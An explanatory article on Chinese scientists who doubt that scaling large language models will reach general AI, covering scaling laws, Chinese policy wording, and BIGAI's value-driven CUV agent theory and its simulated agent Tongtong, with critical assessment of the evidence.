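# Chinese research programmes that reject scaling large models as the path to general AI

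## Scaling, general AI and the Chinese scientists who dissent

Several of China's best-known artificial intelligence (AI) scientists think that large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, will not reach general intelligence however large they get. At institutes in Beijing, they are working on other designs: agents that act on built-in values, systems that combine logical rules with neural networks, hardware and software modelled on the brain, and machines that learn through a body. China's leading AI companies, like their American rivals, still mostly build large language models. The two camps disagree about scaling, the claim that AI improves reliably as it gets bigger.

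### What scaling promises

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a very large set of simple numerical units joined by connections. The strengths of these connections, called parameters, change during training, and current models have billions to trillions of them. Training mostly consists of feeding the network text from the internet and other sources, having it predict the next token (a word or part of a word), and adjusting the parameters to make the token that actually came next more likely. After trillions of tokens, the network has learned grammar, facts and some programming skill without anyone coding them in. Nearly all LLMs use the transformer, a design that Google engineers proposed in 2017, in which the network weighs the earlier tokens of a passage against one another before predicting the next.

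Researchers measure the quality of the guesses by a number, the loss, which is roughly how much the actual next token surprises the model on average. Scaling laws describe how the loss falls as developers add parameters, data and computing power. The simplest form is a power law:

L(C) ≈ a · C^(−α)

Here L is the loss, C is the computing power used in training, and a and α are constants that researchers fit to measurements. Curves of the same shape hold for parameters and for data. More careful versions add a minimum loss, since no model can predict text perfectly. Early measurements on language models put α at about 0.05 for computing power. At that value, ten times the computing power multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a cut of 11 per cent. Halving the loss takes 2^20 times the computing power, roughly a million times.

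Many laboratories built a strategy on these poor returns partly because the returns are predictable. A laboratory can train a series of small models, fit the curve, and forecast the loss of a model a hundred times as costly before paying for it. Small falls in loss have also come with large gains in usefulness. OpenAI's models from GPT-2 to GPT-4 scored better on many tests as they grew. A theoretical argument for scaling is that predicting the next symbol well already takes reasoning, so larger models should have fewer of the current faults. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, credits this intuition to Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist.

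The power law does not prove any of this, because it describes loss and not which abilities appear at a given level of loss. Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025) collect the reasons for doubt in *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*, a brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. LLMs still make reasoning errors and confidently state falsehoods ("hallucinations"), and some studies found that larger models hallucinated more often. Some researchers had reported that abilities "emerge" suddenly past a certain model size, but a 2023 study attributed these jumps to how the tests were scored.

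Many scientists outside China share these doubts. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said in 2024 that models like ChatGPT would not reach human intelligence. François Chollet of Google complained the same year that LLMs had "sucked the oxygen out of the room". Ben Goertzel, a long-standing AGI researcher, thinks an LLM could be one component of a general system but not the whole of it. Hannas and colleagues find the Chinese criticisms much like the foreign ones, which is unsurprising, since Chinese scientists face the same problems and talk to the same people. China is unusual in that such critics head major institutes and that governments have written the alternatives into policy.

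### One Chinese term, two translations

Both camps say their goal is 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*). The last four characters mean "artificial intelligence", and the first two mean "general" or "general-purpose". "Artificial general intelligence" (AGI) suggests a machine that matches humans across most cognitive tasks, while "general-purpose AI" may mean only a system with many uses, which ChatGPT already is. CSET translators annotating a Beijing plan for future industries chose "general AI" because they believed Chinese writers usually mean a broadly capable system, not one that resembles human cognition. Heide, in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, cites a definition from the state-run *Economic Daily*: an AI system with universality, autonomy, creativity and the capacity to learn. This definition requires more than versatility but doesn't compare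 the system with humans.

The likely meaning of the government's phrase has also changed over time. Zilan Qian's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* argues that readers could safely take it to mean "general-purpose AI" in 2017 but no longer can, because the national plan of 2026 lists 通用人工智能 separately from 通用大模型, "general-purpose large models". The consultancy Trivium China, in *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026), calls that plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. That claim depends on how the term is translated, since the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, had already called for attention to 通用人工智能 in April 2023. The dissenting scientists' meaning is less ambiguous, because they generally measure machines against the human mind.

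### Who works where

Zhu Songchun, a computer vision researcher who publishes in English as Song-Chun Zhu, returned from the United States in September 2020 to found the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI). According to BIGAI's own profile in the World Robot Conference's *迈向通用人工智能* (2026), he is also dean of Peking University's School of Intelligence Science and of its AI institute, holds a chair at Tsinghua University, and directs a state key laboratory that BIGAI and Peking University set up together in 2023.

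Huang Tiejun of Peking University founded the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a separate body, in 2018. It builds large models and is also heavily involved in brain emulation. The Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (CASIA), led by Xu Bo, also works on both LLMs and brain-inspired AI, and Zeng Yi runs his Brain-inspired Cognitive Intelligence Lab there.

Zhang Bo's Institute for Artificial Intelligence at Tsinghua University is the home of "third-generation AI". Zhang Yaqin, a former president of Baidu, heads the Institute for AI Industry Research, also at Tsinghua. Tang Jie, a Tsinghua computer scientist, founded Zhipu, now Z.ai, one of China's leading LLM companies.

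### How good the evidence of dissent is

Most English-language accounts of this group trace back to the CSET brief, so its method matters. Hannas and colleagues used research papers and leading scientists' statements to Chinese media and conferences. To find the papers, they searched CSET's merged collection of scholarly literature for work published from 2021 onwards, by mainly Chinese authors, that mentioned both LLMs and general AI under any of their common names. This search found about 35 papers, and web searches, mostly of Chinese institute and research sites, added 43. The lead analyst excluded 15 of the 78 as off topic. A subject expert reviewed the remaining 63 and highlighted 24 as examples of Chinese work on the faults that keep LLMs from generality.

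Hannas and colleagues conclude from this that "major elements in China's AI community" doubt that LLMs can reach general AI through scaling or the addition of images and sound, and are considering or pursuing other routes. They warn that pursuing several approaches could give China a lead like the one it has in solar panels, and they urge the US government to fund alternatives to LLMs too.

The statements show that the doubters exist and hold high posts, but not how common the doubt is. The expert picked the 24 papers because they address LLM weaknesses, and the brief includes no count of Chinese papers that treat scaling as sound. Researchers can also work on a weakness without giving up on the approach. A fair number of the 24 papers are ordinary LLM engineering, with titles about more efficient fine-tuning, better prompts, or adapting a model to a specialist domain. One surveys personal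 assistants built on LLMs, and another describes ChatGPT favourably as a new tool for economists.

The list also draws heavily on a small circle. Peking University appears on 18 of the 24 papers and BIGAI on 10, and Zhu himself is an author of at least six. None of the papers is later than 2024, so their findings concern models that newer ones have replaced. Hannas and colleagues describe the scaling law as a rule that a network's power grows in proportion to its size, data and computing resources. Measured performance grows far more slowly, so their description makes the case for scaling sound simpler than it is. The scientists also have interests, since the director of an institute devoted to an alternative has reason to play down the mainstream approach, much as OpenAI has reason to play it up.

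### Degrees of rejection

Read one by one, the scientists in the brief disagree with scaling to very different extents.

Zhu founded BIGAI on the premise that LLMs are a dead end for reaching human-level cognition, and he says that enlarging existing models "cannot achieve general artificial intelligence". He acknowledges that China's LLM developers have achieved something, but compares it to climbing Mount Everest when the aim is to reach the moon. He argues that LLMs are uninterpretable by nature, risk leaking data, have no cognitive architecture and lack causal and mathematical reasoning. He believes these flaws are inherent to LLMs and that adding parameters will not fix them. According to CSET's *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, which summarises a January 2025 interview with him, he urges China to explore several routes at once, including models of human cognition,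 new algorithms and "small data".

Zeng Yi holds a similar view to Zhu. His team "firmly believes" that AI can be truly meaningful and beneficial to humans only if it mirrors the structure and mechanisms of the brain and of evolution. He took that position in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared, so it is better read as a statement of principle than as a judgment on chatbots. Li Wu, a neuroscientist at Beijing Normal University, criticised scaling more directly in 2024, saying that going from billions of parameters to hundreds of billions will not produce true intelligence.

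Huang Tiejun, Xu Bo and Tang Jie think scaling works but is not enough for general AI. Huang expects the scaling laws to keep holding, but he objects that LLMs learn from a fixed stock of data, whereas general intelligence has to take in information from several senses in real time. He wants to combine three routes: models trained with large amounts of data and computing power, embodied models that learn by trial and reward, and brain emulation.

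Xu and the neuroscientist Pu Muming point out that LLMs grow by adding neurons, layers and connections, and that this falls far short of the brain's variety of cell types, selective wiring and modular structure. They suggest that learning rules from biology might improve or replace backpropagation, the computationally intensive procedure that works out how to correct each parameter during training. They also expect that giving LLMs a body and an environment will help make them more general, so they don't seem to have given up on LLMs.

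Tang's doubts are especially notable because they run against his commercial interest. He says that the scaling law "still has a long way to go" and that it cannot guarantee general AI by itself. He thinks human-level systems will have to be embodied in the world, and that studying how the brain works may be a better source of ideas for building them.

Beyond these three, the other scientists hardly count as dissenters. Zhang Yaqin complains that LLMs compute inefficiently and do not truly understand the physical world, but his essay *人工智能发展的一些观点* (2024) lays out five directions for developing large models, two of which extend them to robots and living bodies. Andrew Yao, the Turing Award winner, also regards embodiment as crucial, but according to Qian he expects large models to remain the foundation for everything that follows.

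### What the authorities have endorsed

Officials and companies in China mostly favour large models. CAICT's *人工智能发展报告* (2024), a yearly survey from a state think tank for information technology, states that the scaling law still holds. Qian reports that nearly all the frontier companies, including Z.ai, MiniMax and Moonshot, are putting more and more into coding agents, much as American laboratories are. The dissenters run their programmes alongside this effort, and they can cite the official line that China should look for general AI by more than one path.

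An early version appears in measures that Beijing's city government issued in May 2023 (on the 23rd according to China Justice Observer, on the 30th according to Hannas and colleagues). Item 11 of the English text (Beijing Municipal Government, 2023) commits the city to "pursue new paths" and names general intelligent agents, embodied intelligence and brain-inspired intelligence. The Chinese original, which Hannas and colleagues quote at more length, specifically supports studying how neurons connect, encode and process information to inspire new network designs.

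Analysts have drawn nearly opposite conclusions from the document. Hannas and colleagues read item 11 as showing that officials see the need for alternatives to LLMs. Heide, writing soon after the document's release, saw a clear shift towards the approach of OpenAI and DeepMind. The balance of topics supports Heide's reading, since ten of the first eleven items concern computing power (three), training data (three) or large models directly (four).

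Wu Zhaohui, then vice minister of science and technology, called on China to explore the development of general AI by multiple paths (多路径) at the China Development Forum on 24 March 2024, according to the official summary in the China Development Research Foundation's *人工智能发展与治理专题研讨会* (2024). These paths were additions to large models, which he described in the same speech as the mainstream technical route. He also credited ChatGPT and Sora, OpenAI's video generator, with opening the way to general AI.

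The idea entered national policy in the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026 to 2030). The forum post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* gives the Chinese wording of the relevant sentence's final clause as 探索通用人工智能发展路径. Xinhua's *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026), on the draft of 5 March, translates this as "explore development paths of artificial general intelligence", and Qian also uses a plural. But Chinese nouns do not mark number, and the clause lacks the word "multiple" that Wu had used, so it supports the plural reading less firmly than the English suggests. The same sentence encourages work on multimodal AI, AI agents, embodied AI and swarm intelligence, which suits some of the dissenters. It does not mention brain-inspired intelligence, which Beijing had named in 2023.

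## BIGAI's theory: agents driven by values instead of data

Zhu Songchun built large datasets himself, but more than a decade before ChatGPT he began to doubt that larger ones would produce intelligence. *‘I have to do it’* (Thao and Ngo, 2025), a profile that draws on his interviews with *The Guardian* and other outlets, traces his career from Ezhou in Hubei province, where his father kept a small grocery. As a computer science student in the 1980s, he read *Vision*, in which the neuroscientist David Marr treated human sight as a mathematical process. The book made him want to describe intelligence with the precision of physics. He earned his doctorate at Harvard in 1996 under David Mumford, who had won the Fields Medal in mathematics before turning to AI. In 2002 he moved to the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), where he stayed for 18 years.

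In 2004 Zhu co-founded the Lotus Hill Institute in Ezhou to build large collections of labelled images for training vision systems. By 2010 he had closed it, convinced that datasets and machine learning alone could not create true intelligence. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton's neural network, trained on such a collection, won the ImageNet image recognition contest, and the boom in deep learning (the training of many-layered networks) began. "Just as I turned my back to big data, it exploded," Zhu wrote to Mumford.

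### The crow and the parrot

Zhu published his alternative in a 2017 essay, and his company DMAI later issued an English version, *AI: The Era of Big Integration*. He complains that AI had split into disciplines with little contact between them: computer vision, cognitive science, language, robotics, machine learning and, as a sixth, game theory and morality. He wants one framework for all six, and he cites a bird as proof that a solution exists.

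Zhu's crow is a wild bird in Japan, described in a study by Nihei Yoshiaki and Higuchi Hiroyoshi. It cannot crack a nut, even by dropping it from a height. It leaves the nut on a road for cars to crush, but traffic makes the kernel dangerous to collect. So it watches how cars stop at a junction, perches on a wire above a pedestrian crossing, drops the nut there, and walks out to eat when the lights stop the cars. A parrot, by contrast, repeats words it has heard many times without connecting them to anything. The crow acts on its own and needs no large dataset, and its brain uses 0.1 to 0.2 watts.

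The comparison illustrates Zhu's theory better than it supports it. Zhu infers that the crow grasps how lights, pedestrians and cars affect one another, but a crow that had only learned when the road is safe might behave the same way. In 2017, when nothing like ChatGPT existed, he was comparing parrots to voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa and to networks trained to recognise faces. He later applied the comparison to LLMs, for example in a feature in *Science* that BIGAI supported and that BIGAI's *Science杂志报道中国科研团队AGI突破* (2025) reprints. Part of it fits LLMs badly, because Zhu's parrot could perform only the task it had trained on, while a current chatbot can translate, write code and solve mathematics problems. His stronger objection is that LLMs have no motives of their own, whereas a crow looks for nuts without anyone asking it to.

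### Small data, big task

Zhu calls the usual method "big data for small tasks". An engineer picks a narrow task such as face recognition, writes a function that scores right and wrong answers, chooses a network, and fits it to many labelled examples. Zhu instead wants "small data for big tasks", where an agent has many tasks in the world and learns each from a few examples because its tasks determine what is worth noticing. In a conference talk, *Small Data for Big Tasks*, Zhu (2023) presented this approach as the way to human-level AI.

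Zhu himself raises the objection that people may need few examples only because millions of years of evolution have already trained them, which looks like big data. He replies that human learning has three stages (natural selection, the inheritance of culture, and decades of individual experience) and that AI research usually considers only the third. But his opponents can use this reply to argue that training an LLM on trillions of words takes the place of evolution and culture, after which the model picks up a new task from a few examples in its prompt. Zhu needs another way to give his agent what people inherit. He also concedes that psychologists and cognitive scientists have no clear answer to how many tasks drive human beings, or what the space of such tasks looks like.

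### What a picture leaves out

Zhu thinks the inheritance consists largely of knowledge about things cameras don't record. Astronomers can observe about 5 per cent of the universe's mass and energy, and he estimates that a similar share of our understanding comes from pixels. He calls the rest the "dark matter" of a scene and divides it into function, physics, intent, causality and utility.

Function is what things are for. A modern kitchen and a medieval one look different, yet people recognise both because they can imagine cooking in each. Physics includes support and stability, which is how a viewer knows at once that a chandelier would fall without its fixing. Zhu combines these two in a rule for interpreting scenes, which favours the interpretation that minimises instability and maximises function. Intent is what a person is trying to do, which a machine can partly infer from where they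 are looking. Causality connects actions with changes in "fluents", Zhu's term, borrowed from Newton, for states that vary, such as the temperature of water or a person's hunger.

Utility measures how much someone prefers one state to another. If a person chooses a over b, then u(a) > u(b). Let f stand for all the fluents in a scene. If the person's preferences are never circular, Zhu treats utility as a landscape u(f), which physicists would call a potential. Its slope ∇u(f) points in the direction in which she wants the scene to change. Someone who preferred a to b, b to c and c to a would have no such landscape, because u(a) would have to be greater than itself. For someone who wants a dress folded, utility rises as the dress goes from a crumpled heap to a neat square.

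Zhu's students applied the idea to chairs. They put several chairs and stools in his office and laboratory, recorded where people chose to sit, and simulated the pressure each seat put on six parts of the body. From these choices and pressures they estimated six curves that together give a comfort score.

The essay's clearest "small data" experiment, published in 2015 by Yixin Zhu, one of his doctoral students, concerns tools. The system learned from a single example, in which a person picks a hammer from a table and cracks a walnut. It was then tested on a new set of objects, where the closest match to a hammer was a wooden table leg. In a second task, a robot had to choose something to shovel soil with from three sets of objects, one of ordinary tools, one of household objects and one of stones. From the tools it ranked the shovel first and a brush second. From the household objects it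 picked a pot and then a cup, and for each it marked where to hold the object and which part should touch the soil.

These are sensible choices, but Zhu gives the rankings without success rates, so they don't show how reliable the system was. The system also relied on a representation the researchers had already designed, with places for shapes, materials, actions and their effects. The one demonstration filled it in. A fair count of the data would include whatever went into that design.

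Zhu's group later took few-example learning to puzzles of the kind found in IQ tests. Chi Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, in a 2024 paper in *Science Advances*, had a model work out the rule behind a puzzle from that puzzle alone, without labelled answers. The model relies on minimax entropy, a method that Zhu, Mumford and Ying Nian Wu had developed in the 1990s to describe visual textures. Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. The "max" step takes some features of the data and finds the most spread-out distribution that still reproduces them, which avoids assuming anything more:

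p(x) = (1/Z) · exp(−Σ λ_i f_i(x))

Here the f_i are the features, the λ_i are their weights, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The "min" step picks the features that make this distribution as narrow as possible. For example, in a row of pictures with one, two and three dots, "one more each time" rules out far more than "the dots are black".

The team reported human-level performance on Raven's matrices, in which the solver completes a grid of shapes, and on number and odd-one-out puzzles. The results are good evidence that a machine can infer a rule from very little data. They are much weaker evidence about the open-ended "big tasks" in the slogan, because the puzzles use a small set of shapes, numbers and rules.

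### From Los Angeles to Beijing

By 2020 Zhu had outlined a theory and wanted the means to build it. According to Thao and Ngo, he had also grown uneasy in the United States because relations with China were worsening and funding had become harder to get after an old grant from Huawei drew suspicion. US federal agencies had put at least $30 million into his research, by *Newsweek*'s count. His daughter, a figure skater, was to compete for China at the Beijing Winter Olympics. He flew to Beijing that August, telling a friend that he was getting resources he could never have in the United States.

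The city government agreed to fund BIGAI, and people close to Zhu told *The Guardian* that he received several hundred million dollars for research over the next five years. According to a CSET study of the institute, it recruited about 30 leading scientists educated at American and British universities. Zhu told state bodies that the project was as important as "two bombs, one satellite", the programme that gave China nuclear weapons and its first satellite.

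### The three parts of an agent

BIGAI's theory now has a formal version, the CUV framework. *A Mathematical Formulation of AGI in the (C, U, V) Framework* (He, Fang and colleagues, 2026), on which Zhu is the last author, describes any agent as a point in a space with three components and its life as a path through that space. In an earlier television interview, reported in Geopolitechs' *What is AGI*, Zhu said that AGI is an agent that learns to grow step by step in mathematical space, and that most people use the term to raise funds.

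U is what the agent knows and can do, written as a set of skills:

U = {u_1, u_2, …, u_N}

Each skill is a function, such as a neural network, that takes a scene and returns, for example, the names of the objects in it, a plan for moving an arm or a guess at somebody's mood. Its parameters change with learning, and a skill counts as "activated" only if its accuracy is above some threshold.

V is the set of values, with one dimension for each kind of thing the agent cares about, such as health, wealth or peace. The dimensions come in three levels. V0 covers the agent's own interests, including safety, food and comfort. V+ adds relations with other individuals, such as reputation, etiquette and responsibility. V++ adds the concerns of a group, and the paper's examples include democracy and the rule of law. The agent starts at the bottom and takes on a higher level once it has satisfied the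 one below. U has matching levels, because caring about another person's feelings requires the skill of reading them.

C, the cognitive architecture, connects the other two. Its first step picks the values that matter now, using a profile of the agent's preferences, θ_agent. The second step picks the skills that could serve those values in scene x:

V_select(V; θ_agent)

U_select(U, V_select, x; θ_U)

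The agent then describes the scene as a parse graph (PG), a diagram whose nodes are objects or people and whose links are relations such as "the pot is on the stove". It also generates graphs of future scenes that it expects to score higher on the selected values:

PG = PGGen(x, U_select; θ_PG)

PG_future = PGPlanGen(x, U_select, V_select; θ_plan)

The path from the present graph to a future graph is a task. To carry it out, the agent can use any standard learning method. He and colleagues give the formula for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as possible:

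π_best = argmax_π E[Σ_t γ^t · r(state_t, action_t)]

Here π is a policy, a rule for choosing actions. The formula gives the policy with the highest expected total reward r over time, and γ, a number below one, makes later rewards count for less.

BIGAI calls the members of U "potential functions" and those of V "value functions". This is confusing after the 2017 essay, where the potential function expressed a person's values. A program that names objects does not rank states as better or worse, so it is easiest to read U as knowledge and skill.

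### Heart and principle

In its 2024 book on standards, ratings, tests and architecture for general AI, BIGAI calls V the heart (心) and U the principle (理), according to the institute's profile on the World Robot Conference site. V represents what the agent subjectively values, and U represents the states and laws of the physical world and human society. The heart should drive the principle, so that the agent generates its own tasks and then completes them. BIGAI calls this "establishing a heart for machines" (为机器立心) and contrasts its "value-driven" agents with "data-driven" models.

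BIGAI argues that V should be in charge because knowledge alone gives an agent no reason to act. A machine may know that toys are lying on the floor and that they would fit in the box, and still have no reason to move them. Values provide that reason and also direct what the machine learns. Land and sea animals both want to survive, as He and colleagues point out, but they acquire different knowledge because they have to survive in different places.

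Zhu links this to the Ming-dynasty philosopher Wang Yangming and his school, the "teachings of the heart" (心学), which Zhu summarises as holding that the reality we see comes from how our minds perceive. The borrowing is loose, because Wang taught that heart *is* principle (心即理) and denied that the two were separate, whereas BIGAI makes them separate systems and has one drive the other. The engineering of the V and U modules does not depend on the philosophy.

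### An agent in an untidy room

The following example is an illustration with invented numbers. An agent is alone in a room with toys on the floor, some spilled milk and a charging point. It cares about tidiness, safety and its own energy, each scored from 0 to 1, and its profile gives them weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2:

V = 0.5 · tidiness + 0.3 · safety + 0.2 · energy

The weighted sum is also part of the illustration, because He and colleagues define a scene's value only as an unknown function of its parse graph.

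U supplies a description of the room, a list of the agent's possible actions, and the predicted result and chance of success of each. V scores each predicted result. For simplicity, a failed attempt is assumed to change nothing.

| Task | Tidiness | Safety | Energy | V | Gain | Chance of success | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0 | – | 0 |
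| Put the toys away | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.9 | 0.24 |
| Wipe up the milk | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.5 | 0.09 |
| Recharge | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.53 | 0.04 | 1.0 | 0.04 |

The agent now has a ranked list of tasks and, without being asked, starts by putting the toys away. When it finishes, it scores the room again. An agent with the same knowledge but a lazier character, say with weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, would expect to lose 0.01 by putting the toys away and gain 0.16 by recharging, so it would recharge. If U did not include the skill of recognising milk, the second task would never appear on the list, whatever the weights.

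A reinforcement learner in the same room would receive a reward of 1 for each toy that lands in the box. Its designer has already chosen the task, so it doesn't start by ranking possible tasks. It tries different movements over many practice runs and learns which ones earn the reward. It may eventually clear the toys faster than the first agent, but it leaves the milk where it is because dealing with it earns no reward. Once the last toy is in the box, it has no reason to do anything else. It will learn to recharge only if a flat battery means it puts fewer toys in the box.

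An LLM starts from a prompt. Given a description of the room and asked to tidy it, the model writes the plan that its training makes likely. That plan will probably cover both toys and milk, because people have written a great deal about tidying, and the model needs no practice in this particular room. It has no readable scores like 0.49 and 0.76 to compare, and it does nothing without a prompt. Developers can easily get around the last limit by connecting the model to a robot and running it every minute with a standing instruction to keep the room tidy and safe and to monitor the battery. The system will then find its own tasks too. BIGAI's design still differs in that its values sit in a separate component that people can inspect and change, which Zhu also presents as an advantage for safety.

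### Is V more than a reward?

A reinforcement learner is also driven by value, so BIGAI needs to show that V adds something. Having several dimensions is not enough, because a reinforcement learner would aim at exactly what the value-driven agent aims at if its toy-counting reward were replaced with the change in V. Letting the selected values depend on circumstances, so that a hungry agent thinks of food, is not enough either. Hunger can be part of the state, and one fixed function can then give a reward for every state.

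He and colleagues place the difference in change over time. They treat reinforcement learning as the special case in which the value function stays fixed, while a general agent gains new values as it grows. They write the whole development as

d(C, U, V)/dt = Evo(C, U, V, t)

where Evo is the rule that says how the three parts change one another. They ask when such learning stops, by analogy with the halting problem in computer science, and use a monkey to illustrate three ways. Its skills can reach a limit, since it will never fly without wings. Its values can do so, when it has enough to eat and sees nothing more worth learning. Or its cognitive architecture may find no higher value or new action to select.

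The mathematics, however, has little to do with minds. The paper proves results for particular forms of Evo, for example that a system moving downhill on an energy function steadily lowers that energy. These are general facts about differential equations and would hold for any three quantities. One case also contains a mistake. The paper assumes a symmetric matrix and then discusses periodic behaviour, which requires complex eigenvalues, but a real symmetric matrix has only real ones. The theory of values would have to be in the content of Evo, which the paper leaves for others to specify.

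Without that content, it is hard to say what makes a change in values an improvement. He and colleagues suggest that if an agent regularly gets higher rewards for putting health first, the selector might give health more weight. But if the agent in the untidy room could adjust its weights to raise its score, it could put all the weight on energy, raising V from 0.49 to 0.80 without moving a toy. Some standard outside V has to rule this out. In Zhu's account, evolution shaped the value function of animals. For a machine, the designers or the people it learns from would have to do this.

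### Where the values come from

The 2017 essay describes a way to learn people's values by assuming that they act rationally and without deceit, observing their choices, and inferring the utility function that explains those choices. This is very close to inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour, and it has the same weakness, because many different utility functions can explain the same choices. The chair study avoided this problem by fixing in advance that comfort depends on the pressure on six parts of the body, and the physics simulation is a real addition to the usual technique. But Zhu limits the essay to "common sense values" that nearly everyone shares, such as a clean bedroom. V++ includes democracy, where people disagree about both the goal and what would count as reaching it.

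He and his colleagues say that values can also grow from within or by imitation, as when children copy their parents, and they let θ_agent encode both innate preferences and learned cultural norms. This allows for different cultures but does not settle which norms a machine should learn, or from whom. The abstract of Zhu's ICLR talk, *Framework, Prototype, Definition and Benchmark*, describes BIGAI's virtual girl Tongtong as "driven by her own value system". In the theory, at least, people have to supply the initial dimensions, their order from self to society and the starting preferences.

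Much of U also comes from people. The paper suggests building the parse-graph generator from an object detector and a second neural network, both "trained on large-scale labeled datasets". The second learns by reducing the mismatch between its graphs and graphs that other agents have labelled. The authors expect such training to generalise to unseen scenes, as developers of large models do of theirs. This is hard to reconcile with "small data", and with Zhu's complaint in 2017 that scholars who trained networks on hand-labelled pictures were building parrots.

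The paper's two tests of completeness do not remove the difficulty. An agent has "cognitive completeness" for a scene if some setting of its parameters can produce every graph that a reasonable person might form of that scene. It has "task completeness" if it can find every future scene that would raise its values, and a path to each. The first test only requires that suitable parameters exist, and a large enough neural network may well pass it. Passing does not show that an agent could find those parameters from a few examples, which is the promise of "small data, big task".

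## BIGAI's agent Tongtong and its test for general intelligence

BIGAI's main demonstration of its theory is Tongtong (通通), a computer-generated girl in a simulated home. The institute unveiled Tongtong at an exhibition in Beijing on 28 and 29 January 2024, according to The Star's *Award-winning AI scientist who left US for China* (2024). BIGAI calls it the world's first general intelligent agent. Researchers had for years put AI agents into simulated homes, in systems such as VirtualHome and AI2-THOR, but people defined the tasks in advance, whereas BIGAI claims that Tongtong finds its own tasks.

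### From a tabletop to a town

In the television interview that Geopolitechs transcribed, Zhu said Tongtong's world began as a desktop with toys, where the agent learned to pick up, move and stack objects. BIGAI then added a room to walk and dance in, an apartment with three bedrooms and a washing machine, parents and grandparents, a younger brother called Tian Tian, a kindergarten and finally an "AI Town". There Tongtong has to find out who is responsible for a cat by going back and forth between several people.

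Zhu presents this as growing up. It is hard to tell how much the agent learned and how much the engineers added, because BIGAI was also replacing its underlying software. Yan (2024) reports in *Say hi to Tong Tong, world's first AGI child-image figure* that by April 2024 the institute had trained Tongtong with the second versions of its operating system and programming language. To show that the agent develops by itself, BIGAI would have to keep the code fixed and record how performance improves with experience.

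BIGAI describes this software in its brochure for the World Robot Conference. The operating system, TongOS, runs the agent's perception, reasoning, learning and action, and manages intentions, values and tasks instead of programs and files. TongPL is a language for building agents on the U–V theory, with tools for discovering tasks and splitting them into steps. TongSim simulates the world, including physics and chains of cause and effect, and BIGAI uses it to train and test agents. A sister platform, TongVerse, does similar work for humanoid robots.

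The version of the simulator described in *TongSIM* (2025) runs on Unreal Engine 5.6, a video game engine. It has 115 scenarios and 28 ways for agents and human users to interact with the simulated world. Researchers control it with Python programs, and a separate module matches the characters' facial expressions to their speech. A simulator is cheap, safe and repeatable, but a program could read an object's exact position from the game engine instead of working it out from an image, as a robot in a real kitchen would have to. BIGAI lists perception among its agents' abilities but does not specify in the brochure how much Tongtong works out from images and how much the simulator supplies.

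BIGAI also promotes agents for particular jobs under Tongtong's name. It reports 95 per cent accuracy for health monitoring and warnings at a hospital branch in Beijing, and a 40 per cent gain in lesson-preparation efficiency across more than 100 schools. It gives no baselines for these figures. Both concern narrow jobs, which Zhu contrasts with "big tasks" in his slogan.

### A crooked picture and some spilled milk

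Visitors to the 2024 exhibition could interact with Tongtong. According to the South China Morning Post's *World’s first AI child unveiled in Beijing by award-winning Chinese scientist*, a Tongtong programmed to like tidiness would straighten a crooked picture frame on its own initiative, finding a stool to stand on if the frame hung too high. If someone spilled milk, it would fetch a towel and wipe it up.

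BIGAI's papers suggest how the program gets from noticing the crooked frame to using the stool. It would choose its task much as the agent in the untidy room does. The parse graph records the frame's angle, and a room with a straight frame scores higher than the current one because the programmers gave tidiness a high weight.

The formal definition of a task comes from Peng, Han and colleagues (2024), in *The Tong Test*, on which Zhu is the last author:

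T = (φ_initial, φ_target)

Each φ is a set of states of the world that have certain features in common:

φ = {s | f_i(s) = t_i, i = 1, …, k}

Here s is a state, f_i measures one feature of it, and t_i is that feature's required value. For the picture, the only feature needed may be the frame's angle from the horizontal, which must be 0. Any room with a straight frame then belongs to the target set, even if the agent knocked over a lamp on the way. To prevent such damage, the designers must add more features to the target or rely on the agent's other values.

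Tongtong then plans how to turn the frame. The agent is too short to reach it from the floor but could from a stool, so the planner adds fetching the stool as a subtask. The agent carries the stool over, climbs up and turns the frame.

BIGAI states that Tongtong combines neural networks, probabilistic inference and symbolic logic in one loop. In its brochure, it does not specify which steps use which method, but the papers point to a likely division. Neural networks would recognise the frame and the stool. The parse graph and the plan are symbolic, made up of explicit objects, relations and rules that a person can read. Probabilistic inference would estimate what the agent cannot observe, such as another person's beliefs.

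Tongtong's use of a stool to reach a high object may have impressed visitors most, but AI researchers were already working on a similar problem in the 1960s. In the "monkey and bananas" problem, a monkey must push a box under hanging fruit to reach it. A symbolic planner can solve this if programmers have described the objects and actions in advance. It would be more informative to see whether Tongtong uses a crate or a pile of books when nobody has given it a rule for them.

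When Tongtong wiped up spilled milk, the newspaper took it as a sign that the agent could interpret human intentions. But an agent that favours tidiness would also wipe up milk in an empty house, so the behaviour doesn't require understanding anyone's intentions. A visitor could test for that understanding by deliberately putting milk on the floor, perhaps for a cat.

### Why the test needs a changing world

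Peng and colleagues think that existing tests cannot recognise a general agent. The Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass as human in a typed conversation, covers only language, and its pass-or-fail result depends on the judge. Standard benchmarks measure what Peng and colleagues call data generalisation, or good performance on new examples of a familiar task. Peng and colleagues want to measure task generalisation, or how an agent copes with situations that nobody has defined for it. In a home, for example, the agent might come across a crying baby, a hundred-dollar bill on the floor beside a spilled coffee, or a small child who wants sharp scissors.

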